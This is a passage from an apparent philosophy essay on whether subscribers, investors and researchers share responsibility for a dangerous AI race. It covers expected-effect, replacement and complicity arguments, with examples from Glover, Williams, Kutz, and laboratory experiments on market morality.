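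Budolfson points out that if only the expected effects of a purchase matter, factory farmers could make it acceptable to buy their chickens by behaving worse and raising many more than they could sell. No single purchase would then affect the number of animals raised. A developer could likewise make subscribing acceptable by building so many data centres that no single subscriber could affect the number. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt that only expected effects matter.

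Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, defends the calculation. Slack makes triggers rarer but doesn't remove them, and a rarer trigger may have a bigger effect. Richard's customers can ignore the trigger only because they know exactly where it is and how many shirts he sells. Most shoppers know that suppliers have some slack, but not how close a supplier is to its next decision. Effects may also take years to appear, because lower profits this year can discourage investment later. Hedden adds that the argument doesn't require the expected effect to equal the average one. If the suffering of one chicken outweighs the pleasure of eating 100, it is wrong to buy a chicken even if each purchase adds only a hundredth of a chicken to expected production.

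Budolfson seems clearly right that nobody can settle such cases without knowing how the market works, and Hedden concedes this. How much slack matters depends on the stakes. In the example above, each data centre did 50 million dollars' worth of harm. Slack that cut the chance of a trigger to a tenth would reduce the expected harm from 500 dollars to 50, and the subscriber could keep the subscription. If each data centre did 5 billion dollars' worth of harm, slack would have to cut the chance by a factor of more than 300 to justify keeping it. A little spare capacity should therefore not reassure people who think that the race could kill a large part of humanity.

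### A drive on a Sunday

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong accepts a conclusion much like the subscriber's in the case of climate change. In a 2005 essay, he considered taking a Sunday afternoon drive, just for fun, in a car that burns a lot of fuel. He argued that climate change is too vast for one drive to make a difference, and he found no moral principle that showed the drive to be wrong. He still thought that governments ought to act and that citizens ought to press them to do so.

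A single drive is a very small part of a person's emissions, however. Spiekermann cites the philosopher John Broome's estimate that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country destroy more than six months of healthy human life. A flight from London to New York emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide, which does tens of dollars' worth of damage. A short drive may do no detectable harm, but considering each Sunday separately doesn't make a habit of driving every Sunday harmless. Likewise, the subscriber should probably consider several years of payments rather than one letter or spreadsheet.

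Telling people to drive as they like and put pressure on the government also faces a difficulty, because one citizen's letter to a legislator seems just as insignificant as one drive. A natural reply is that the letter has a small chance of doing a great deal of good, as Parfit argued about voting. But then the small chance that the drive will do a great deal of harm must count too. Political action might still be the better use of time if an hour of it has a larger expected effect than an hour less on the road, but that would be a difference of degree and would not show that the drive is beyond criticism.

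### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky doubts that expected effects can solve every case, because she thinks that sometimes one act can't make a difference. She is just as critical of philosophers who appeal to fairness to get around this. Garrett Cullity, for example, argues that if a group ought to do something, it is unfair for some members to leave the work to the others. Nefsky asks us to imagine a group pushing a car up a hill. One man, called Small, has the muscles of a two-year-old. However hard he pushes, the car goes no faster and the others have no less to do. It would be odd to tell Small that pushing is his fair share of the work, because his pushing does none of it.

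It may be unfair just to keep something that others have given up, but that unfairness doesn't explain why people who kept their water should pour it into the cart as the others did. They could correct the unfairness by emptying it onto the ground. A reason to put it in the cart has to involve the thirsty men.

Appeals to participation have the same problem. Christopher Kutz argues that people can be accountable for what a group does if they intend to take part in it. But a torturer who learns that one turn of the dial makes no difference, and then turns it for 50 dollars, may not intend to take part in torture. Kutz allows that people can also take part by expressing their support. Nefsky replies that one could then wear a T-shirt in support of the thirsty men and keep the water. She finds similar gaps in other moral theories. For example, a generous person gives water to people who need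 it, but giving water isn't generous if it does no good.

Nefsky suggests that philosophers have confused making a difference with helping. An act makes a difference if the outcome would have been different without it, and it helps if it plays a significant part in bringing the outcome about. She thinks an act may help even if it makes no difference, though most people assume it can't. If a candidate wins by a million votes, no single vote made a difference, but it would be strange to say that none of the votes helped the candidate win. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, similarly holds that each of the two gunmen is connected to the death by the causal role of his own shot, rather than by the mere fact that he belongs to a group of killers.

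The water cart suggests why some acts help and others are useless. Until the cart is full, the men may go thirsty because too few people have added water, and each pint makes that less likely. Once it is full, another pint just spills. By this test, cancelling a subscription could help slow a developer that depends on its customers' money, if enough other people might cancel too. It would not help if the developer already had more money than it could spend.

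This explains why it can make sense to join a boycott that no single person can make succeed, but it is less useful for deciding how much a person should sacrifice. If an act helps without changing anything, it is hard to say whether it justifies giving up a 20-dollar monthly subscription or a career. Kagan's method at least gives a figure to weigh against the benefits of the subscription, even if it is mostly guesswork.

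### The subscriber, the saver and the researcher

The views disagree most about the subscriber. By Parfit's 1984 standard, subscribing is wrong if customers together do serious harm and each of them knows it, even if no single customer could change the result. Kagan would ask whether the expected harm is greater than the benefit, and Budolfson would ask how much slack the developer has. By Sinnott-Armstrong's reasoning, the subscriber could keep using the assistant, even to write to a politician about AI. On Nefsky's approach, the subscriber has some reason to cancel if other people might do so too. Because the subscriber has read only a few headlines, the knowledge that Parfit's standard requires is harder to establish, but uncertainty alone does not reduce the expected harm to zero.

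The critics' argument looks weaker in the saver's case. When an index fund buys shares on the stock market, the money normally goes to the previous owner and not to the company. The purchase can still raise the share price slightly, which makes it easier for the company to raise money later. This is the sort of slow effect on investment that Hedden has in mind, but it has no obvious counterpart to the butcher's crate. A saver with 200 dollars invested in a developer worth a trillion dollars owns one five-billionth of the company. The relevant measure is what would change if the saver sold, which may be much less than a five-billionth of the harm the company does. Basing the saver's share of responsibility on the size of the holding would repeat the mistake about the miners.

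For the researcher, the first premise looks false. Suppose that each month sooner a powerful model arrives adds one in a thousand to the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. A researcher who saves the company a day then adds about one in 30,000 to that chance, or 33 expected deaths. A laboratory has slack too, since a day saved on one part of a model makes no difference if everyone is waiting for another part. But even if only one saved day in ten brings the model forward, the average is still about three expected deaths per day saved, and few people would call this insignificant. (If faster progress prevents more deaths than it causes, the researcher has a reason to hurry, by the same arithmetic.) Sinnott-Armstrong's point about the Sunday drive doesn't help someone whose work has effects on this scale. The researcher would do better to argue that the company would have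 hired somebody else.

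## The argument that someone else would do it anyway

If the researcher resigned, the company would advertise the job, and somebody else would probably be training the same models within a few months. The researcher could therefore argue:

1. If I refuse this work, someone else will do it.
2. That person will do it as well as I would, and as soon.
3. So the race will go on at the same pace and end in the same way, whether or not I take part.
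4. If an act makes an outcome no worse, the act is not wrong because of that outcome.
5. So my work is not wrong because of the race.

This is the replacement argument. The subscriber also relied on the fourth step, but thought subscribing made no difference because 20 dollars a month is too little to matter. The researcher can admit that the work has large effects, and even that each day it saves causes several deaths on average, and still argue that it makes no difference because a substitute would save the same day.

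In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover separated the argument that someone else would do it anyway from the argument that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the village goes just as hungry, and Glover concluded that each bandit had still done as much harm as stealing one lunch. Adding up tiny harms does not answer the replacement argument, because if another bandit were waiting to replace anyone who stayed at home, staying at home would leave the villagers with no more food.

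Glover's main example was a scientist who works on chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, truthfully, that someone else would take the job. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman note in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* that Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 also argued that if Britain stopped supplying arms, someone else would supply them. Glover pointed out that a hired killer or a guard at a Nazi gas chamber could make the same excuse. Hardly anyone would take it seriously from them, but if only consequences matter, it is hard to say what is wrong with it.

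### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a more sympathetic chemist in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a new doctorate, poor health and small children, and cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George says that he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will stay open even if George refuses, and that he knows the job would then go to a chemist with no such scruples, who would pursue the research more enthusiastically.

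George therefore has a better excuse than Glover's scientist. If he refuses, his family stays poor and the weapons arrive sooner. A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their good and bad results, would tell him to take the job.

Williams thought this answer came too easily. It makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. It also treats his opposition to these weapons as one more preference to add to the sum, although it is one of the convictions he has built his life around. If George must drop it whenever other people's plans change the total, his actions no longer express anything he believes. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

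George's colleague tells him what will happen if he refuses. A real researcher has to estimate it, so the disagreement about George may apply to few real cases.

### How much of a worker the market replaces

When one person leaves a field, employers have to pay slightly more to attract a replacement. Higher pay draws some people in, but it also leads employers to offer slightly fewer jobs. When pay rises by 1%, the elasticity of supply, $\varepsilon_S$, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises, and the elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon_D$, is the percentage by which the number of jobs falls.

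Suppose that 1,000 people work in a field, that the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and that the elasticity of supply is 1.5. A 1% rise in pay would bring in 15 people and remove 5 posts, which would make up for the loss of 20 workers. To make up for the loss of one worker, pay has to rise by only a twentieth of that. This brings in three quarters of a person and removes a quarter of a post. In general, the fall in employment for each worker who withdraws is

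$$\frac{\varepsilon_D}{\varepsilon_D + \varepsilon_S} = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 1.5} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

These figures are averages. In roughly one withdrawal in four, the field loses a whole post, and in the other three, only the person doing the work changes. If the researcher in the earlier example worked in this field, replacement would reduce their effect from three expected deaths per saved day to slightly less than one, but would not remove it.

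The answer changes a great deal with the elasticities, and the numbers below are only illustrations.

| Elasticity of demand | Elasticity of supply | Posts lost when one worker withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | unlimited | 0 |

A worker who withdraws is fully replaced only if employers want a fixed number of workers at any wage, or if an unlimited number of equally good people would do the work at the current wage. A warehouse in a town with high unemployment may come close to the second condition, but a laboratory that needs people who have already trained frontier models does not, because few such people exist and it takes years to produce more. Higher pay adds few of them in the short run, so the elasticity of supply is low and the field loses most of a post when one of them withdraws.

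But AI companies want such people very badly and can afford to pay them, so the elasticity of demand is low too, which makes replacement more likely. In the third row, where both elasticities are 0.1, half a post disappears. Over ten years, students will train for the well-paid jobs, and replacement will be more complete than it is now. As AI systems become able to do more of the researcher's work, the supply of substitutes will come closer to unlimited.

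It also matters whose loss one counts. Suppose that the developer fills the researcher's post by hiring someone from a rival. The developer has replaced the researcher completely, but now the rival has a vacancy. If the rival fills it from a third company, that company has one. The chain ends only when somebody enters from outside the field or a company gives up looking. Researchers who ask only whether their own employer would find someone will therefore overestimate how replaceable they are in the race as a whole. (For the same reason, a researcher who resigns from one developer to join another has hardly withdrawn at all.)

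### A substitute who is slower, later or worse

Even if the company is certain to replace the researcher, the resignation may still slow it down. Suppose that the researcher saves the company 20 days a year, the best available substitute would save 18, and the post stays empty for three months. In the first year the substitute saves only 13.5 days, 6.5 fewer than the researcher would have. In each later year the difference is two days. At about three expected deaths per saved day, the resignation prevents roughly 20 deaths in the first year and six in each later year.

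The delay in replacing someone matters more in an AI race than in most jobs. If an accountant's post is empty for three months, the accounts are late and somebody catches up. But if the race is dangerous because it leaves too little time for safety work, then its critics want delay, and three months without a key person provides some.

Differences between people can also count in favour of staying. George's rival would have developed the weapons faster. A researcher who reports faults might be replaced by someone who ignores them, so resigning could make the models more dangerous. Some founders of AI companies similarly argue that a careful firm should lead because the others would be worse. But this is a flattering thing to believe. If two candidates for a post each think that the other would be the reckless one, at least one of them is probably wrong, and neither is in a good position to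 tell which. George relied on the word of a colleague who wanted him to take the job.

A fair comparison should include what each candidate would do without the job. Glover observed that the other applicants for a weapons job probably do not choose their work for its benefit to society, so one who is turned down has only a moderate chance of doing something useful instead. The scientist who refuses on principle can look for a useful project. So even if the two would be equally good at making weapons, it may be better for the scientist to be the one who does other work.

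### What a refusal does to other people

Glover thought that the appeal to substitutes often fails because it ignores the side effects of refusing. Scientists who take a weapons job make such work a little more respectable among colleagues who trust their judgement. Someone who refuses on principle gives colleagues a reason to think again, and can criticise the research afterwards without looking like a hypocrite. Applicants who wanted the job but didn't get it usually just complain about the shortage of posts, so the overall effect depends on who takes the job.

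Glover also doubted the plan of taking the job in order to do it badly, in which a scientist would hold the research back by working just fast enough to keep the post. That would mean lying to colleagues every day for years. Few people can confine such a habit to one part of their lives, and those who manage it may come to despise themselves.

Some side effects feed on themselves. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Glover called these effects spirals, and refusals can produce them too. Suppose that a company needs one specialist and can ask ten people, each of whom would refuse with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is

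$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

If nine people in ten would say no, the chance that all fifty candidates say no is only about 0.005, so in a large enough pool the outcome depends on the least scrupulous person.

One well-publicised refusal might make everyone else slightly more reluctant, so that each refuses with a probability of 0.95. The chance that the post stays empty would then rise from 35% to 60% with ten candidates, and from about 0.5% to 8% with fifty. A researcher's example therefore has the most effect where specialists are few, which is also where employers have the most trouble replacing them.

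Glover imagined an obscure scientist with a large family, little money and almost no chance of other work. Nobody would notice if this scientist refused a job, and the side effects might well favour taking it.

### Whether a true excuse is good enough

Glover thought one should accept the argument if a substitute is certain to step in, is just as able and can start right away, and if nobody will hear about the refusal.

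He did not think it would help to ask what would happen if everybody did the same because, as the philosopher David Lyons had argued, the answer depends on how one describes the act. If every biologist worked on chemical weapons, the results would be terrible. But if biologists worked on them only where someone equally qualified would otherwise have done so, the world would contain exactly as many weapons as before. If people applying the test may not take account of what others will do, following it becomes dangerous. One country might have to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

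Glover also rejected absolute rules such as "never work on chemical weapons". The list of such rules would be enormous, because people could defend so many different acts by saying that the acts make no difference. He saw no principle for deciding what belonged on the list.

Glover gave more attention to what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel Prize lecture, the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that a simple, brave person will not take part in a lie, even if the lie comes to rule the world. Glover admired people who live like this but thought that others will probably suffer because they refuse to do wrong themselves. He applied the criticism to another of Williams's examples, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen of them if a visitor shoots one. In Glover's view, a visitor who refuses out of concern for his own integrity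 puts it above nineteen lives.

This criticism has force when refusing makes things worse, as in the visitor's case and to a lesser extent in George's, but much less when the replacement would do no more harm. If the outcome for everyone else is the same either way, the researcher who refuses is not keeping clean hands at other people's expense, and the main difference is who gets the salary.

There is also good reason to doubt the fourth step of the argument. Suppose a hired killer knows that the client has a second killer on call. The victim will die that afternoon whatever the first killer does, but the first killer still commits murder by pulling the trigger. Parfit's two gunmen raise the same problem. Or suppose the staff of a shop are looting the till, and one of them takes the last 100 dollars, knowing that a colleague would otherwise have taken it a minute later. The owner is 100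 dollars poorer either way. This employee has less to regret than a lone thief, in that staying at home would not have saved the money, but the employee still stole it and has to give it back.

Someone whose substitute is waiting can therefore answer the complaint "you made things worse", but not the complaint "you did this to me". Which complaint fits the researcher depends on what is wrong with the work. If training a model exposes people to a danger that nobody has the right to impose on them, a researcher who helps train it wrongs them, as the employee wrongs the owner of the shop. If the work is legitimate in itself and the only objection is that it speeds up the race, most of that objection disappears when someone else really would have done the same work.

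Glover added that when the argument does succeed, it may sometimes be best to keep quiet about it. He put this at the very end of the essay, where he said he was hiding it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the essay, explains the worry that people would use bad versions of the argument to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour.

### When everyone gives the same excuse

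Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, discuss an imaginary company that builds computer emulations of human brains, which might be able to suffer. The company could argue that treating the emulations well would slow it down and let less ethical rivals, who would treat them worse, capture the market. Bradley and Saad reply that this rationale is "perversely self-fulfilling". If every company acts on it, they create much of the competition that each of them feared.

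The same thing can happen with the researcher's excuse. Suppose ten people could do a certain job and all ten would prefer that nobody did it. Each is willing to accept it only because the other nine would. Each is right about the others, and the job gets done. But if each expected the other nine to refuse, all ten would refuse, and they would again be right. This is the stag hunt again, with one good and one bad outcome, both stable.

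Even so, the objection doesn't show that any one of the ten has made a mistake, because a person who refuses alone hands the job to the next in line. Bradley and Saad concede that the company's rationale may not be decisively undermined by being self-fulfilling, and they describe the ethics of technological races as "admittedly vexed".

The objection does show that the ten can't use the excuse together, because there is no eleventh person who would do the work instead. It also gives each of them a reason to find out whether the others are really willing. A researcher who says "I would turn this down if you would" risks little and may discover that the excuse was only a guess about what the others would do. Bradley and Saad suggest that the leading company has a special burden to avoid contributing to a dangerous race. That seems right when its rivals are hurrying mainly to keep up with it.

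The objection is much weaker against enthusiasts. George's rival has no scruples about making weapons and would take the job whatever he expected George to do, so trust among reluctant chemists would not keep it empty. How far the AI race is self-fulfilling in this sense therefore depends on how many of the people in it would rather go slower.

### How people behave when others could replace them

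Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people act on this excuse, but their experiments can't establish whether the excuse is valid.

Much of this work follows a 2013 study of markets and morals by Armin Falk and Nora Szech. They showed people a video of mice dying in gas, then offered them a choice between 10 euros and the life of a mouse. The mice were left over from animal research and would have died anyway, and the experimenters bought and cared for those that people saved. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports that 46% of the 124 people who decided alone took the money. Other participants bargained in pairs, a buyer and a seller, over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of the 36 sellers, 72% were willing to accept 10 euros or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

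Bartling and colleagues noticed that the people who decided alone had done so once, while the sellers had bargained ten times. They ran a new experiment with 666 students in Zurich, who could take up to 20 Swiss francs by cancelling a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. They varied separately whether the students decided in a market and whether they decided repeatedly. The table gives the share of students willing, at least once, to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less.

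| | One decision | Ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left with the bottom right reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly, but the difference comes from having ten chances to be selfish instead of one. The market made no difference among people who decided once, and no statistically significant difference among people who decided ten times.

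Ziegler and colleagues did find that the market itself had an effect when they compared people over the same number of rounds. Over four rounds, 89% of people trading in a simple market cancelled a charitable donation at least once for a payment no larger than the donation, compared with 59% of those who decided alone. Whether markets erode morals is therefore still in dispute.

These studies provide little evidence about replacement in particular, because in the bargaining experiments either member of a pair could save the mouse or the donation by refusing. A 2020 study by Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber tested it more directly. People in groups of eight decided at the same time, and eight mice died if even one member chose the money. A member who expected somebody else to choose it would therefore not expect to save any mice by refusing. Members of these groups were significantly more likely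 to choose the money than people who each decided alone about one mouse.

Ziegler and colleagues also ran the most direct test of replacement in a market. Five buyers and five sellers could make up to 15 trades, and each trade cancelled a donation of 1.50 euros for measles vaccine. The early trades earned the two traders a few euros between them, but the last three earned only 20 cents each. One version limited each person to three trades, so a person who held back saved some of the donations. In the other, anyone could make all 15, so someone else could always step in. A hundred people took part in each version. They made 78% of the possible trades with the limit and 99% without it. For the least profitable trades, the share of people who tried to take part was 32% with the limit and 83% without it.

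The researchers also formed groups of people who all cared moderately about the donations, to check whether a few unscrupulous people had produced this result by taking every trade that the others left. These groups still made 99.8% of the trades. In another test, the researchers told some participants that many people had tried to make a certain trade in an earlier session, and told others that hardly anyone had. Among participants who had to move first, 70% of those told that many people had tried to make the trade also tried, compared with 44% of those told that hardly anyone had. This fits the replacement argument, although people may also copy what others do.

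Participants did not think that being replaceable made it right to trade. They rated cancelling a donation as about equally inappropriate in both versions, but did it more often in one of them. Their excuse that someone else would trade anyway was largely true, since a trader who held back alone would have saved almost nothing. But in the last three trades, they gave up 4.50 euros of vaccine to earn a total of 60 cents. Ziegler and colleagues point out that people who expect others to trade selfishly turn out to be right even if the others have moral concerns and are only reasoning the same way, much as Bradley and Saad feared.

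A strong enough norm may prevent this. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reported that people did not use the replacement excuse where a social norm condemned the selfish act, but where no norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else might do so. The published version, by Bartling and Özdemir (2023), says only that the data are consistent with a clear norm having this effect. The traders in the vaccine experiment broke a norm, but on average they rated what they did as only "somewhat" inappropriate, so the norm may have been too mild to stop them. People disagree about whether it is acceptable to train frontier models at all, so a researcher who wants to use the excuse is unlikely to face a clear norm against training them.

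Hearing the excuse from someone else can change what people choose. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) reports preliminary results from 2,369 people in Germany who chose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions. One choice was between an 85-euro flight from Munich to Paris and a 110-euro train journey. For a fifth of the participants, the researchers carried out one choice by paying them the difference in price or donating to a climate charity. Some participants read that the plane would leave anyway and that somebody else might take their place. This made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose the flight than people who read nothing. A similar message about a cotton shirt had about the same effect, though the evidence was weaker, and one about imported apples had no clear effect.

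Other participants read that the plane would leave anyway and that their seat might stay empty. This raised the share who chose the flight by 12.1 points, more than twice the increase from the first message. Both messages made people more willing to fly, although only the first said that someone would replace them. Perhaps the claim they shared, that the plane would leave anyway, persuaded people. But neither message mentioned that airlines eventually cut flights when fewer people buy tickets.

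## Complicity in what others do

Suppose a shop employee lends the key to the till to a colleague, knowing that the colleague will steal from it. The employee has stolen nothing but is still partly to blame for the theft. This is complicity, which means being responsible for other people's wrongs because one knowingly contributed to them or took part in them. Criminal law treats some of the same cases as aiding and abetting. Most people in the AI race do not decide how long a developer tests its models, so if they are to blame for such decisions, it is usually through complicity.

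### Accomplices, partners and beneficiaries

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together do more than make a secondary contribution. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a guide to their framework, gives the example of a bank robbery, in which the lookout and getaway driver are robbers just as much as the people holding the guns. A teller who opens the vault at gunpoint also contributes to the robbery but is not to blame.

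An accomplice also differs from someone who causes the harm directly. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, compares two parents. One kills a toddler by leaving the child locked in the house without food for a month. The other fails to stop someone from poisoning the child and is at most complicit in the killing, because the poisoner's wrong comes between the parent's failure and the death. Similarly, a developer that knowingly releases an unsafe model wrongs the public directly, while the company that sold it the chips can at most have helped.

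Merely benefiting from a wrong does not make someone complicit in it. Gardner imagines foreign companies that profit from cheap infrastructure that a country built with slave labour. The companies may be acting wrongly, but they did not help cause the slavery. Likewise, a saver whose fund gains value because a developer cut its tests is not complicit just because of the gain. It would be different if investors' hopes of such gains had encouraged the cut.

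### A thousand planes over Dresden

In February 1945, Allied bombers set fire to Dresden and killed about 25,000 civilians. At least 1,000 planes and 8,000 men took part, so no crewman made much difference to the result. *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology* (Hormio, 2017) examines how the philosopher Christopher Kutz used this raid in his book *Complicity* (2000). People often assume they are responsible only for outcomes they controlled or made a difference to. By that standard, perhaps none of the 8,000 men was responsible for the firestorm.

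Kutz instead proposed a Complicity Principle, under which people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in the wrong or harm, "independently of the actual difference I make". Their accountability depends on a participatory intention, which is the intention to do one's part in something a group does. Suppose one friend buys wine for a picnic and another buys cheese. Although each purchase belongs to one person, the picnic belongs to both because each shopped for it. Each crewman likewise flew to do his part in the raid, so the raid was something he did with the others.

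This leaves open how much blame each man deserves. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of the book, Kutz writes that a participatory intention meets only a "threshold condition", which makes a person accountable in some form. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that nobody can blame one bomber for destroying Dresden, since no single bomber destroyed it. A survivor could blame him for taking part in its destruction, but Gilbert thought this too obvious to need a theory. Hormio disagrees, because people so often think that playing a small part excuses them.

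### Colleagues and rivals

Kutz's account fits colleagues in the same firm fairly well. He imagines an engineer who designs control modules for household products and has reason to believe that his employer also puts them in land mines. The engineer does not want to sell mines, but he works there voluntarily and could find out more, so Kutz thinks he is accountable to the victims. Kutz considers a clerk who ships both blenders and mines less accountable, because the job takes less thought, and the vice president who sells the mines more accountable, because she intends to sell them.

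An employee could answer a charge of complicity by describing the job more narrowly. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, discusses Kutz's example of Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory gets money from the US Defense Department. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz thinks she can't sincerely believe this, because her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. Pauer-Studer objects that some people rationalise so well that they feel no tension. She would ask whether Miriam's description is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution, whatever Miriam believes.

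The AI researcher could not easily pass this test by claiming to do no more than make training more efficient. The developer pays for efficient training because it wants more capable models sooner. The researcher therefore intends to do a part in building them and, on Kutz's view, is also accountable for the foreseeable results, even those the researcher would rather avoid.

Rivals are a harder case. Kutz counts a game of chess as something two people do together, even though each wants to win, so competitors can share an intention. But chess players both want there to be a game, whereas Firm A would probably be glad if Firm B closed, because it could then build its model at a more comfortable pace. Firm A intends to build a model before Firm B does, not to do its part in a race. If the two firms lobbied together against a safety law, they would share an intention, and the Complicity Principle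 would then apply to the lobbying.

### Pollution and other harms without a plan

Kutz recognised that many serious harms have no common plan behind them. In *Problematic Accountability*, another chapter of the book, he calls these "unstructured collective harms" and gives pollution as the main example. Polluters do not intend to do their part in polluting, so the Complicity Principle does not apply in the usual way.

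Kutz therefore looked for weaker grounds of accountability. One is participation in a shared way of life. Gun sellers run separate businesses, but Hormio explains that Kutz would blame, as a group, the sellers who are routinely indifferent to the violence that follows from their trade. They share lobbying efforts, manufacturing standards and the belief that selling guns is acceptable. Another ground is what people's choices show about their character. If someone keeps a small comfort because giving it up would make no difference, others may suspect that the person would be just as indifferent when it would make a difference. Kutz did not consider such symbolic reasons strict moral demands, but people might demand this of themselves when it takes little sacrifice.

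AI developers resemble the gun sellers, since they hire each other's staff, compare their models on the same benchmarks and mostly agree that it is acceptable to build them. Subscribers resemble the gun sellers less. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith doubts that Kutz's account covers ordinary consumers, because she finds it implausible that people shop intending to take part in a collective failure to resist sweatshops. Hormio replies that they need only intend to take part in a consumer lifestyle with foreseeable harms. But almost any large harm is a foreseeable result of somebody's way of life, so this reply makes subscribers complicit in a great many things and has little to do with AI in particular.

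### Gardner's objection

Gardner thinks that Kutz drops the causal requirement for complicity too quickly. In his view, accomplices always make a difference through the people they help. If someone lends a burglar tools and the burglar leaves them in the van, the lender has tried to help and failed, which isn't complicity, just as attempted murder isn't murder. If the burglar uses the tools, the lender is complicit, even if the burglar could have got in without them.

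The disagreement matters when a contribution has no effect. Suppose one crewman's bombs all fail to explode. Kutz would still hold him accountable for the raid. Gardner would say he only tried to contribute, unless his presence helped in some other way. Lepora and Goodin would count the bombs as a contribution, because they judge acts by what people could expect beforehand. They would also count a researcher's year of work that the developer throws away. Their approach seems best for someone deciding whether to take a job, who can't know which work the company will use.

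Gardner also answers the replacement argument. An arms dealer who says that somebody else would have made the sale is using his competitors' wrongs to cancel out his own. But he has to answer for his own sales in a way that he does not have to answer for theirs. He can cite their sales in his defence only if he made his own in order to prevent them. A founder who really does build frontier models to stop reckless people from building them first may meet this condition, but a researcher who took the job for the salary, and only later reasoned that someone else would have taken it, does not.

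### Degrees of complicity

Lepora and Goodin's book, *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), grades complicity by four factors: how bad the main wrong is ($B$), how responsible the accomplice is for contributing ($R$), how large the contribution is ($C$), and how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose ($S$). *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes the accomplice's blame as

$$(R \times B \times C) + (R \times S).$$

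Suppose a wrong has a badness of 100 and someone freely and knowingly makes a contribution of 0.05. With $R = 1$ and no shared purpose, the blame is 5. If the person also wants the wrong to succeed and $S$ is 10, the blame rises to 15. The teller at gunpoint has an $R$ of zero and so no blame, however useful the open vault is to the robbers. The formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation, because nobody has units for these quantities and because the second term, taken literally, adds as much blame for sharing a shoplifter's purpose as for sharing a murderer's.

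$R$ depends on whether the person acted voluntarily and whether they knew, or could and should have known, that they were contributing and that the act was wrong. $B$ measures how bad the wrong is, not how much the wrongdoer is to blame. Suppose Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. If Jim shoots her, he does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame. Likewise, even if competition partly excused a developer for cutting its tests, the investors who demanded the cut would not necessarily have the same excuse.

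The size of a contribution depends partly on how essential it is, which Lepora and Goodin call its centrality. They consider every way the wrong could come about and measure the share, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is necessary. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a developer will train a dangerous model on its usual supplier's chips, a 20% chance that it will use a rival supplier's chips, and a 10% chance that it will make its own. The usual supplier's contribution then has a centrality of 0.7. On this measure, replaceable contributions still count, but for less.

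A contribution also counts for more if it is hard to reverse or if few other people's choices come between it and the wrong. A scientist who helps plan a nuclear bomb contributes more to the plan than one who does technical work to someone else's specification, though both are complicit.

The resulting blame is *pro tanto*, which means it counts against a person but other considerations may outweigh it. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies the framework to fertility clinics whose boards encourage doctors to sell unproven extra treatments. A doctor who provides them contributes a great deal, because the clinic can't sell most of them without a doctor. That doctor owes some response, which could just be raising concerns and being open about the situation. A doctor who knows what colleagues are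 doing and says nothing is acquiescing, which Stanbury and colleagues distinguish from complicity.

### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic theologians drew up a similar scheme much earlier. *Cooperation with evil* (2019) finds its central distinction in the writings of the eighteenth-century theologian Alphonsus Liguori. Cooperation is formal if the helper intends the wrong, and material if the helper foresees it without intending it. Only material cooperation can be justified, and it requires a good enough reason.

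*The Principle of Cooperation* (Keenan and Kopfensteiner, 1995) gives the example of a servant who carries his master's letters to a lover. The servant cooperates formally if he approves of the affair, and materially if he only wants to keep his job. Denying that he shares his master's intention does not always rule out formal cooperation, because his conduct may have no other plausible explanation.

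The textbooks that priests once used to advise people on such cases also recognised degrees of complicity. Rubio (2017), in *Cooperation with Evil Reconsidered*, quotes Thomas Slater's rule that a helper needs a more serious reason when the sin is more serious, or when the help is closer to the sin or more necessary to it. This is very close to Lepora and Goodin's list. The main difference is that Lepora and Goodin treat a shared purpose as adding to the blame, while the Catholic rule forbids it outright.

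Rubio criticises the textbooks for paying little attention to large social harms. Heribert Jone, who wrote one of them, thought the usual duty to help the poor did not extend to a whole country in extreme need, because one person could give away everything without solving the problem. The subscriber's argument that their own contribution is insignificant has the same weakness.

### Five participants compared

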